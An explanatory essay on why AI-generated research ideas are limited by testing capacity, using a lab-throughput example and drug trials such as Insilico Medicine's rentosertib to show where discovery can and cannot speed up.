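As AI makes the early stages of research easier, testing and checking can become the bottleneck. Discovery can still speed up while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and one in ten works. If AI triples the number of ideas, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month and the queue gets longer. If AI also ranks the ideas well enough that one in five of those tested works, the laboratory makes two discoveries a month with the same equipment. Even perfect ranking could not take it past ten. To go further, the laboratory would need more equipment or quicker tests, and robots could provide both for some kinds of experiment.

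Medicine has steps that are much harder to shorten. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. A better AI could have found the drug sooner, but doctors would still have had to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see what happened to their lungs.

Slow trials delay each drug but don't limit the number of drugs. If AI found a hundred promising treatments in a year instead of ten, companies could test them at the same time, as long as they had enough patients, doctors and money. Patients would wait just as long for the first of them, but could then get up to ten times as many new treatments a year. AI could raise the number further by choosing drugs that were less likely to fail. But if each new drug depended on the results of the last trial, each round of research would take at least as long as a trial.

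Regulators could also shorten trials by accepting earlier signs of success, such as a change in the blood after three months instead of fewer deaths after three years. But researchers can't tell whether an early sign is reliable until they have compared it with what later happens to patients. The wait for results is longest for treatments meant to slow ageing. An AI might design one in an afternoon, but a trial that measured how long healthy 40-year-olds lived would take decades.
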